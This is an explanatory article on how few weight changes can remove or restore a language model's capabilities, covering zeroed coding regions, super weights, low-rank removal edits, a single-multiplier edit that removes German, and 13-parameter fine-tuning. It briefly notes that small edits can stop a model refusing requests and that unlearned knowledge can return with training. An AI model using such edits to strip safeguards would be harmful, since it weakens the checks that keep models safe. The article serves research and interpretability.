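# How few parameters need to change to remove or restore a model capability

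## What does it mean to change few parameters?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by doing arithmetic on a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 7,615,487,488 of them. Changing a tiny share of a model's weights can make it unable to write code, change its answer about one landmark, or stop it from refusing requests. Small changes can also bring out abilities. Published figures for the size of these changes range from thirteen numbers to nearly every weight in the model, and much of that variation arises because researchers count different things.

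### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a neural network as layers of simple processing units, with a weight for the strength of each connection between units. The weights of a layer are stored in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Text reaches a layer as columns of numbers called activations. The layer multiplies a column $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get $y = Wx$, and after a few more steps the result passes to the next layer. The weights stay the same for every input, whereas activations exist only while the model processes a particular piece of text.

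Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. In Meta's Llama 3 family, these two parts have seven matrices per layer, so the 70-billion-parameter version, with 80 layers, has 560 such matrices.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of a large body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each error. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) lets it produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. Each of these methods changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W' = W + \Delta W$, where the update $\Delta W$ contains the change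 to each weight.

Researchers can also overwrite activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, stresses that this alters one pass through the network, whereas a weight edit alters every pass. The two kinds of experiment can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, so researchers need to check a result about activations before treating it as a result about parameters.

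### Removing and restoring, and what the target is

A capability here is a task the model can do at some measurable level. Removing it means changing the weights so that the score falls to what a model without the ability would get, while scores on other tasks hold steady. That baseline depends on the test. Blind guessing gets 25% on a quiz with four choices per question, but zero on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems where only working code earns credit. Restoring a capability means bringing the score back to its old level, also without changing the scores on other tasks. The literature also covers small changes that bring out an ability the model had shown weakly or not at all, though nobody had removed it. These cases raise the same question of how few parameters need to change.

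The target of a change can be a skill, a fact or a behaviour. Coding is a skill that applies to an unlimited number of problems and relies on other skills, such as reading English and doing arithmetic. The Colosseum's location in Rome is a single fact, and an edit to it succeeds if the model gives the new location even when the question is rephrased, without changing the locations it gives for other monuments. Refusal is a behaviour. A model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it, so a small change that stops the refusal is poor evidence about how large a change it would take to teach or delete the underlying knowledge.

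In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe editing facts, adding skills and suppressing unwanted behaviours as different uses of one procedure, in which researchers identify a region of weights and then modify, train or remove it. Sharing a procedure does not justify applying a parameter count from one kind of target to another.

### Measures of size

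A square matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of seven or eight billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. Suppose we multiply a column $u$ of 4,096 numbers by a row $v^\top$ of 4,096 numbers and add the product to the matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ then changes by $u_i v_j$. If neither $u$ nor $v$ contains a zero, all 16.8 million entries change, but 8,192 numbers are enough to describe the change. A researcher could reasonably report either figure as the number of parameters changed.

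The larger figure is the number of changed entries. The smaller one is the number of trained parameters, if $u$ and $v$ were chosen by training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common fine-tuning method, trains this kind of update. It freezes $W$ and learns $A$ and $B$ in $W' = W + AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. For the matrix above, LoRA trains $8{,}192 \times r$ parameters.

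The number of trained parameters can be much lower. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trains a short list of numbers that sets the mix of fixed random matrices, combines the result with directions taken from $W$, and uses the same list for many of the model's weight matrices. Training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, can then change matrices throughout the model. Reproducing the change also requires the random matrices and the original weights, which are not included in the 26 bytes.

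The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, or equivalently the fewest column-times-row products that add up to it. The example has rank one, and a matrix of this shape can have rank at most 4,096. Deleting a single direction from a matrix is also a rank-one change. If $u$ is a unit column vector, replacing $W$ with $W(I - uu^\top)$ subtracts the product of the column $Wu$ and the row $u^\top$, so the layer stops responding to the part of its input along $u$.

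The next measure is straight-line distance in weight space, given by the Frobenius norm $\|\Delta W\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$. The last measure is the number of bits needed to write the change down. The table compares three changes to the same matrix that all move it the same distance. The columns for free numbers and bits describe a general change of each form, at 16 bits per number.

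| Change | Changed entries | Free numbers | Rank | Distance | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40, including its position |
| A column times a row moves every entry by 1/4,096 | 16,777,216 | 8,192 | 1 | 1 | 131,072 |
| Each entry on the diagonal moves by 1/64 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 | 65,536 |

Real updates show the same mismatch between sparsity and rank. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL typically leaves at least 70% of the weights unchanged, while the changes use nearly every available direction. These updates are "sparse but full-rank", like the diagonal in the table.

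The number of weights that change also depends on how a computer stores them. The common bf16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a weight that changes too little rounds back to its old value. In a first round of fine-tuning runs in Altaf's *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), storing the weights in bf16 left 77–98% of them unchanged, and the apparent update was an artefact of rounding.

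Real fine-tuning updates have full rank in the strict sense, so researchers use less strict measures. In one small fine-tuned model, Altaf counted the directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest and got 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for random noise. But the same update's stable rank, which is $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ divided by the squared strength of the strongest direction, was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both figures are correct. They differ because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. A claim that fine-tuning is "low-rank" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

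How far the parameters move also doesn't determine what a change does. When Altaf gave a model a random update as large as the one from its post-training, its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 60% to 5%.

### Why removal and restoration are different questions

Suppose a model's output on some task depends on two parts, A and B. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the two simplest cases. If the task needs both parts, breaking either one stops the model from doing it, but when both are broken, repairing A alone doesn't restore it. If either part is enough on its own, breaking A alone has no effect, but when both are broken, repairing A restores the task. Breaking a part therefore tests whether it is necessary, while repairing it tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other. The guide is about activations,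 but the same logic applies to weights.

Transformers contain both arrangements. When researchers disable certain attention heads (the units that make up the attention part of a layer), backup heads take over some of the work, about 70% in a measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. This redundancy makes a component look dispensable even when it is doing the job. In the simplified model that Khemais analyses, deleting any one of several redundant components changes nothing, but replacing any one of them with its value from another input can flip the decision. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that an intervention that shifts a behaviour shows only one way to change it, and that others may exist.

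Removing a capability can require changing very few parameters where a lot of computation passes through one point. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports an extreme case. Zeroing a handful of individual weights in the open model OLMo-1B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 3,663. But weights that matter this much are not necessarily good ones to train. Training only weights of this kind, chosen by their size, with everything else frozen, reduced accuracy on a science quiz to the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen positions in the same matrices improved accuracy slightly.

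A restoring change can also be small because the model already has the rest of what the capability needs. Twenty-six bytes can hardly hold a method for solving word problems, so the method must be in the frozen weights, and the trained parameters must put it to use. After a deliberate removal, the size of the restoring change likewise depends largely on whether the procedure erased the information or only suppressed it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model had stopped producing the names of certain fictional authors, and further training on similar questions about other authors brought the names back.

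### Matched controls and collateral damage

Deleting any 1% of a model's weights does some harm. Before concluding that a particular 1% is responsible for the model's coding ability, a researcher has to show that deleting a different 1%, called a matched control, does less harm. Kum and colleagues use a strict control. It takes the same number of weights from each matrix as the suspected coding region, with the same spread of sizes, and shares no weights with that region. The sizes have to match because zeroing a large weight is a bigger change than zeroing a small one. Otherwise, a method that happened to pick large weights would seem to have located the coding region precisely when it had only done more damage.

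Cruder controls can still be informative when the gap is wide. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by zeroing their outputs lowered its score on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, by about 41 points. Switching off five random heads lowered it by about 6, with a spread nearly as large as the drop. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their average values instead of zeros caused a similar loss of 36 points. This rules out the possibility that the damage came from the zeros themselves, which are an unnatural input for the layers that follow.

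A control shows that the choice of weights mattered, but not whether the change harmed other abilities, so researchers also test those before and after. Kum and colleagues tested common-sense reasoning, general text prediction and maths alongside coding. Common-sense reasoning held up fairly well, and text prediction got worse, as measured by perplexity, but did not collapse. Maths scores fell in every condition, so they call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), which compares each deletion with a random one of the same size, also finds that mathematical reasoning depends on the neurons selective for code, even though the maths problems are in English. Without the maths tests, the removal in each study would have looked more selective than it was.

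Unlearning is the deliberate removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. Researchers usually check it with a retain set, which is material on which the model's performance should not drop. Li and colleagues point out that a model can pass this check even after losing much of its ability to learn anything new, because the check measures only the model's current performance.

### Why every reported minimum is an upper bound

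With these pieces in place, the quantity at issue has a fairly exact form. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of a model, $\Delta$ for a change to them, $s$ for the score on the target task and $s_j$ for the scores on other tasks. The smallest removal is the solution to

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \text{size}(\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(\theta+\Delta)\le \text{floor},\qquad s_j(\theta+\Delta)\ge s_j(\theta)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } j,$$

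where $\varepsilon$ is the side effect the researcher will tolerate. For restoration, the first condition becomes a score at or above the old level. The footprint of a capability is the smallest $\Delta$ that anyone has found.

Nobody can find the smallest change by exhaustive search. A model the size of Qwen2.5-7B has about $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of weights, before one considers triples or what values to give them. Researchers instead rank the weights by estimated importance and delete from the top, or consider only a convenient form of change, such as a low-rank update. When a method succeeds, it shows that a change of that size is enough, but there may be a smaller one that the method did not find. The minimum is harder still to find when the change is measured in bits, because the length of the shortest adequate description is uncomputable, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues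 (2026) note about their own estimates in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

Every term in the formula can change the answer. Kum and colleagues tested regions at four cut-offs, from the top 0.1% to the top 1% of weights, so the smallest region that worked shows only that the threshold for their method lies between two cut-offs. The model and the way of choosing weights also matter. Subramanian and colleagues wrecked five models by zeroing weights at positions known from earlier work, but zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. Tolerance for side effects matters most, because with no limit on $\varepsilon$ one can remove coding ability by ruining the whole model.

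An edit can look more or less damaging depending on the test. After the zeroing in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, which means the model could no longer write usable text. The same model still scored 60.5% on a four-choice science quiz, down from 73.3%.

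## How much of a model must be deleted to remove a capability?

The simplest way to remove a capability is to set some weights to zero. The number of weights depends on how well the researcher guesses which ones matter. Kum and colleagues needed to zero about 24 million weights to remove coding ability from an eight-billion-parameter model. Other methods change far fewer numbers, and in two cases just one. But changing a single number can break the whole model, and finding the right one can take a great deal of computing.

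### Scoring each weight

Let $\mathcal L(x)$ be the model's prediction error on a text $x$, and let $\theta_i$ be one weight. Zeroing the weight changes it by $-\theta_i$. The gradient $\partial\mathcal L/\partial\theta_i$, which training computes anyway, is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. Multiplying the two predicts the effect of deletion:

$$\mathcal L(\text{with }\theta_i=0)-\mathcal L(\text{as trained})\ \approx\ -\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

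A weight scores high when it is large and the error is sensitive to it. One pass over the data scores all the weights, whereas deleting them one at a time would take billions of tests.

Kum and colleagues add these products up over a body of text $\mathcal D$, which they divide into domains $d$:

$$I_{\mathcal D}(\theta_i)=\sum_{d\in\mathcal D}\Big|\,\theta_i\sum_{x\in d}\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\Big|.$$

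If a weight helps on one text and hurts on another in the same domain, its products partly cancel. Taking the absolute value for each domain before adding the domains together prevents cancellation between domains.

They compute one set of scores on code in ten programming languages ($\mathcal C$) and another on Wikipedia articles in six natural languages ($\mathcal W$). Each set ranks all the weights in the transformer layers. To get the capability region, they take the top fraction $k$ of the code ranking and remove every weight that is also in the top fraction $k$ of the Wikipedia ranking:

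$$R=\text{top}_k(I_{\mathcal C})\setminus \text{top}_k(I_{\mathcal W}).$$

Llama-3.1-8B has about 7 billion weights in its layers, so with $k=0.5\%$ each list holds about 35 million. The subtraction removes roughly a third of the code list and leaves 23.7 million weights, or 0.34% of the total.

The subtraction comes from MathNeuro, a method that Christ and colleagues published in 2025 to isolate the weights behind mathematical reasoning. MathNeuro uses only forward passes, without computing gradients. In 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots proposed selective pruning, which deletes parts of a model to unlearn a chosen behaviour. Kum and colleagues combine MathNeuro's definition of a region with a gradient-based score from a separate study of coding.

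The score is an estimate that is accurate for a small change to one weight, but zeroing 24 million weights at once is a large change to many. Weights that back each other up can also each get a low score. Subtracting the top 0.5% of weights for Wikipedia leaves in the region any weight that ranks just below that cutoff, even if it is useful for ordinary prose. The region therefore has to be tested by zeroing it and measuring what the model loses.

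### Zeroing the coding region

The table gives the results at $k=0.5\%$ for three models trained to follow instructions. HellaSwag is a common-sense test in which the model picks the sensible ending for a short description. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Weights zeroed | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.3 |
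| | coding region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.3 |
| | matched control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.3 |
| | coding region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.8 |
| | matched control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.3 |
| | coding region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.5 |
| | matched control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.9 |

No model solved any programming problems after losing its region, while the control deletions lowered scores by only 2 to 6 points, so the choice of weights clearly matters. HumanEval tests Python, which Kum and colleagues had left out of the code corpus. Deleting a region they found with other programming languages removed Python ability as well, so the region can't consist of weights that serve the syntax of one language.

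Deleting much smaller regions already causes most of the loss in performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting a region at $k=0.1\%$ lowered the HumanEval score to 28.7, and deleting one at $k=0.25\%$ lowered it to 3.7. The comparison is less clean at $k=1\%$, because the control alone reduced the score to 47.0.

The evidence that the removal is selective is weaker. Deleting Llama-3.1-8B's coding region lowered its score on GSM8K's maths problems by 63.5 points, against 7 points for the control. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text nearly doubled, even though the subtraction was supposed to protect that kind of text. For this model, the experiment supports the claim that coding needs the region, but not that deleting the region removes coding while preserving arithmetic. Subtracting the Wikipedia list does little to protect maths, since encyclopedia articles contain few worked calculations. Also subtracting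 a list of weights that matter for maths problems would show whether deletion can remove coding without damaging maths.

The other models look better. Llama-3.2-3B kept 55.5 of its 68.5 points on GSM8K, though its perplexity rose by 62%. Mistral-7B lost 22 points on GSM8K, but its control lost 15, so most of the drop comes from deleting that many weights of that size, not from which weights were chosen. Mistral-7B's common sense was almost intact, and its perplexity rose by only a quarter.

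A score of zero also doesn't prove that the capability is gone, because a model that had only stopped indenting its lines properly would score zero too. Even if zeroing such regions stops the model from using the capability, the regions may not store it.

### The region after compression and further training

Developers routinely change a model's weights before releasing it, so a region would be of limited use if it no longer applied after such changes. Quantization rounds each weight to fewer bits, and pruning zeroes weights that contribute little. Kum and colleagues applied three 4-bit quantization methods and three pruning methods that zero 30% of the weights. For a seventh comparison, they fine-tuned each model twice from the same starting point on 500 general instructions, once training all the weights and once using LoRA.

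They then zeroed the reference model's region at the same positions in the altered model. Across all 21 combinations of model and method, the HumanEval score fell to zero or close to it, while the matched controls kept between 61% and 115% of the score, which can rise slightly by chance. The LoRA comparison differs a little because the region comes from the fully fine-tuned model and is tested in the LoRA-trained one. The two models shared a starting point and a small training set, so they probably remained similar.

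Repeating the scoring on the altered model gives a different region, which typically contains about 60% of the old one, with a range from 22% to 73%. Sampling noise can't account for this difference, since repeating the procedure on an unchanged model with different texts reproduces at least 92.7% of the region on average. Yet zeroing the new region also stops the model from coding in nearly every case. Since zeroing either of at least two different sets of weights can remove the same model's ability to code, it is misleading to speak of *the* coding region.

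In 20 of the 21 cases, zeroing only the weights that appear in both the old and the new region did more damage than zeroing those that had dropped out or those that had newly come in. The number of weights zeroed doesn't explain the difference. In Llama-3.2-3B after one kind of quantization, zeroing the 4.2 million shared weights lowered the HumanEval score from 48.8 to 0.6, whereas zeroing 6.1 million that had dropped out lowered it to 18.9. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B after the crudest form of pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. There the two regions overlapped least, and zeroing the shared weights did the least damage.

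This comparison also used smaller deletions than the main experiment. In a pruned copy of Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 14.8 million shared weights took HumanEval from 57.9 to zero. GSM8K fell from 79 to 58 and perplexity rose from 8.8 to 11.6, which is less damage than the larger deletion caused. Kum and colleagues ran no matched controls in this part of the study, but it still illustrates why a reported footprint is only an upper bound. Filtering the region through a second ranking left more than a third of it undeleted, and no coding ability returned. All the figures come from single runs on models of three to eight billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the regions survive heavier compression or longer training.

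### Removing a capability with a low-rank update

Zeroing is a blunt tool, because a weight that serves coding may also serve something else. Training an update gives finer control. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, trained LoRA adapters to make a model confuse right and wrong answers. For each question $x$ they supplied a correct answer $y^+$ and an incorrect one $y^-$, and training reduced the gap

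$$\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x).$$

One of their questions asks for the French word for "cat", with *chat* as the right answer and *chien* as the wrong one. When the gap between the two answers reaches zero, the model assigns both the same probability. Another term in the training objective penalises the adapter for producing any output on general text, and two more keep its weights small and mostly near zero.

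The study's standard setting trains a rank-two update for each of the seven matrices in every layer. For Llama-3.2-1B, the study's main model, this means training about 1.4 million parameters, but the updates can change all of the roughly 970 million entries in those matrices.

Fu and colleagues tried to remove 24 abilities from this model, one at a time. On average, accuracy on the targeted ability fell from 67.5% to 41.6%, while perplexity rose from 11.1 to 13.9 and a general score across all the tasks fell from 0.497 to 0.472. The results varied widely between abilities.

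| Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity (11.1 before) | General score (0.497 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 11.1 | 0.516 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.2 | 0.480 |
| Dialogue | 82.5% | 0.0% | 13.6 | 0.413 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.4 | 0.379 |
| Language generation | 100.0% | 77.8% | 50.6 | 0.415 |
| Language understanding | 100.0% | 96.7% | 13.6 | 0.477 |
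| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.0 | 0.519 |

Arithmetic disappeared without measurable harm to anything else, a far cleaner result than zeroing produced for coding. Spatial reasoning didn't disappear at all. The attempt to remove language generation mostly failed and more than quadrupled perplexity. Fu and colleagues attribute such cases to circuitry that generation shares with most other uses of language. That explanation is plausible, since a model that can't generate text can't do much else, and no update can remove a task without damaging the abilities it consists of.

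The individual rows are not very reliable. Each task had 200 to 400 examples, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and the researchers filtered, and a tenth of them formed the test set. The spatial reasoning test had 40 questions, so the apparent gain there is one extra correct answer.

A score of 0% may not mean that the capability is gone. In the main experiments, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%. If the 24-task results use the same measure, a model that scores 0% consistently gives the wrong answer a higher probability, which it can only do if it still distinguishes the two. However, some scores for the unedited model are as low as 12%, which suggests a different measure. At least some of the edits do reverse which answer is more likely. On one question about who received a gift,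 the right answer was 31 percentage points more likely than the wrong one before the edit and 22 points less likely after it.

Fu and colleagues take their results as evidence that capabilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces of the weights. They compared ranks of one, two, four and eight on five tasks and found that higher ranks generally removed less. On common-sense reasoning, for example, rank two lowered accuracy by 21 points and every other rank lowered it by 3. But a rank-four adapter can represent any rank-two update, so the difference must come from training. One possible cause is that LoRA multiplies its update by $\alpha/r$, which halves each time the rank doubles if $\alpha$ stays at 16. The experiment shows that rank two is often enough, but not how many dimensions a capability has. It also doesn't show that the update deletes anything, because an added matrix can instead interfere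 with a capability that is still in the weights.

### Single weights that break the whole model

The smallest reported deletions are single weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that Llama-7B produces gibberish without one particular weight. Zeroing it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70% to 35%. When they kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 next largest, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Some of those 7,000 were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain its importance.

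A super weight has a large effect because it multiplies an unusually large input. Super weights sit in the last matrix of an MLP, usually in an early layer. Each output of that matrix is a sum, $y_j=\sum_k W_{jk}x_k$. When an unusually large input $x_k$ is multiplied by an unusually large weight $W_{jk}$, the product dwarfs the rest of the sum and $y_j$ becomes a huge activation. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total that passes to the next layer, so the activation persists through the rest of the network whatever the prompt. After training, later layers depend on it. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B shrank this activation by 75%.

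This also makes super weights easy to find. Yu and colleagues run the model once on a single prompt and look for a layer where the last MLP matrix has a spike in both its input and its output. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and the highest count was six, in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Versions fine-tuned to follow instructions had super weights in the same places as the original models.

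Without its super weight, the model tends to predict the most common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B normally continues with "cold" at a probability of 81%. After the deletion, its top choice was "the", at 9%. Yu and colleagues report that restoring the spike by hand, with the weight still at zero, recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the spike accounts for only part of the weight's effect. The 42% figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the restored scores equal the original ones to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%.

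Deleting super weights does not remove one skill while leaving the others intact. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951 and destroyed its ability to write text. Such results show how few weights it can take to ruin a model, but they provide almost no evidence about how many hold a particular skill.

It is unclear how common super weights are. The five models in which Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect may still have them, because in those models they zeroed the largest weights and did not look for activation spikes. Yu and colleagues had already found that deleting thousands of large weights has little effect. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post, provides better evidence by applying the spike test to mixture-of-experts models. These replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each piece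 of text through only a few of them. Wesel found spikes, and therefore candidate super weights, in all the models, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when the candidates were zeroed. It had three super weights, each in a different expert.

Wesel suggests that most mixture-of-experts models avoid super weights because their training penalises them for relying too heavily on any one expert, and that Qwen3-MoE applies this penalty more loosely. Nobody has tested this by training models that differ only in the penalty. The sample is small, and in the models that survived, the spikes may come from a part of the network that the search doesn't cover.

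### Removing German with one number

A single number can be selective if it controls the right thing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for such things by taking weight matrices apart. The work comes mainly from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. It writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a small remainder:

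$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta.$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes along one direction in its output, $u_c$. A matrix can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues train their decomposition so that the model needs as few pieces as possible for any given text, and its output stays the same when any combination of the other pieces is wholly or partly switched off. During training, an opposing algorithm searches for the combinations that change the output most, which exposes pieces that only appear to be unneeded.

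They applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of the pieces were in use, and on average 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Many pieces respond to a recognisable kind of text, and an automatic procedure labelled them.

A Goodfire researcher then tried to remove German from the model by putting an adjustable multiplier in front of each of a few pieces and training only the multipliers. The first attempt used 16 pieces and damaged other languages along with German. According to the labels, most of the 16 responded to foreign text in general, and only one responded to German alone. Training only that piece's multiplier worked better. The model's prediction error (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on German rose to about 10.8 nats, the same as if it gave all 50,277 items in its vocabulary equal probability.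 Its error on English rose by less than 0.1 nats.

The single multiplier left French and Spanish almost intact, although the training objective protected only English. Rank-one LoRA adapters, with about 55,000 trained parameters, often severely damaged both. The multiplier did damage Italian, and the texts that activate the piece suggest that it responds to Italian as well as German, so its label was incomplete.

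The edit needed only four fragments of German text, compared with 32 for LoRA, and it has one trained parameter, the piece's multiplier. But the piece spans a 768-by-768 matrix, so changing the multiplier can alter 589,824 weights. Someone who had only the original model would need another 1,536 numbers to describe the piece.

Most of the computation happens before the edit, during the decomposition. The decomposition took 400,000 training steps and processed about 13 billion fragments of text, a quarter of what the model had trained on. It also required a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each text. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, that network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. The decomposition's training data included German text and the material from which the labels came. The multiplier could be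 a single number because the decomposition had already done nearly all the searching. Later edits can reuse the pieces, which reduces the average computation per removal.

The better solution made the multiplier negative rather than zero, so the piece pushed the model's predictions in the opposite direction. This raised the error on German to the level of a uniform guess. A model that had only lost its German would do better than that, because it would still predict common vocabulary items more often than rare ones. The edit therefore steers the model away from correct German predictions. The test model is also tiny and barely coherent, and whether one piece would control a language in a model a hundred times larger remains open.

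### Important weights can be bad ones to train

A weight that matters for removing a capability isn't necessarily useful to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, which had scored 60.7% on the science quiz. Its score fell to 25.3% when they trained the top 100 weights and to 26.3% when they trained the top 4,096. Also training each weight's immediate neighbours in the matrix, about 37,000 parameters in total, didn't help. But training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised the original score to 64.2%.

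Subramanian and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of coordination, since the selected weights change while everything that depends on them stays fixed. A low-rank update instead changes whole rows and columns together. When they applied a low-rank update with 1.3 million trained parameters to the same matrices, the score reached 68.8%.

A simpler explanation may be that the training steps were too large. A small change to a weight that multiplies a very large activation has a big effect on the output, so a step size that is harmless for other weights can be far too large for that one. All the runs used the same step size. In one of the runs that included neighbouring weights, the training error rose from 2 to 202, as commonly happens when steps are too large. Repeating the experiment with much smaller steps would help to distinguish the two explanations.

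The result is also less about super weights than its framing suggests. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so a set of 100 or 4,096 must consist almost entirely of other large weights. The comparison with random positions comes from one run, at one set size, in one model. The collapse itself is better supported, because it recurred at every set size Subramanian and colleagues tried and in the larger OLMo-7B.

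They also looked for critical positions inside a successful LoRA update. They picked the 1,000 entries where a trained update was largest, held those positions fixed, and trained again. OLMo-1B averaged 62.8% over three runs, compared with 62.7% with nothing held fixed.

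## How few parameters must be trained to bring out a capability?

Training a hand-picked set of individual weights worked badly for OLMo-1B. To train fewer parameters, researchers usually let every weight in a matrix change, but only along a few directions fixed in advance. Morris and colleagues trained just 13 parameters this way and reported a gain of 15 percentage points on grade-school maths for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Later experiments suggest that this model could already solve most of the problems, and that other model families need many more parameters.

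### Random subspaces and biases

In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues asked how many free numbers a neural network needs to learn a task. They froze the starting weights $\theta_0$, drew a random matrix $P$ with one row per weight and $d$ columns, and trained only a list $z$ of $d$ numbers:

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz.$$

Changing any number in $z$ changes all the weights at once, in proportions that $P$ sets. The task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ at which the network reaches 90% of the score it gets from ordinary training.

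Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied this method to pre-trained language models in 2020. RoBERTa, an early model with a few hundred million weights, needed only about 200 trained numbers to reach 90% of full performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer. The 90% threshold is lenient on this task, because about two-thirds of the sentence pairs match and a model that always answers "yes" already scores most of what the threshold requires.

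Another approach trains only the biases and leaves the matrices unchanged. Many networks compute $y=Wx+b$, where the bias $b$ is a column of numbers that the layer adds whatever its input. In 2021, Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg found that training only the biases often matches full fine-tuning on language tasks. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning by adding one trainable vector at the end of each layer and training the vectors with RL on maths problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that makes 131,072 trained parameters. The instruction-following version rose from 66.0% to 87.2% on GSM8K, the same score it reached when they trained all its weights. The other three models they tested ended 5 to 7 points below full training.

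### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

Even rank-one LoRA trains 2.5 million parameters when applied to every attention and MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-7B. At rank $r$, LoRA trains $r(d_\text{in}+d_\text{out})$ parameters for a $d_\text{in} \times d_\text{out}$ matrix. Each of the model's 28 layers has two 3,584 × 3,584 attention matrices, two 3,584 × 512 attention matrices, and three 3,584 × 18,944 MLP matrices. The heights and widths of all 196 matrices add up to 2,523,136.

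LoRA-XS, which Bałazy and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this dependence on width. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of column-times-row products in order of strength. Let $U$ hold the $r$ strongest output directions, $V$ the matching input directions, and $\Sigma$ their strengths. LoRA-XS freezes all three and trains only a small square matrix $R$ between them:

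$$W'=W+U\Sigma RV^\top .$$

$R$ has $r^2$ entries regardless of the model's width, so the 196 matrices need 196 trained parameters in total at rank one and 784 at rank two.

TinyLoRA, the method of Morris and colleagues, replaces $R$ with a mix of fixed random matrices $P_i$ and trains only the $u$ coefficients $v_i$:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top .$$

The main experiments use $r=2$. The update then takes the input's components along the matrix's two strongest input directions, mixes them as determined by the $v_i$, and outputs the result along the two strongest output directions. Higher values of $r$ gave worse results, perhaps because they make the few coefficients harder to train.

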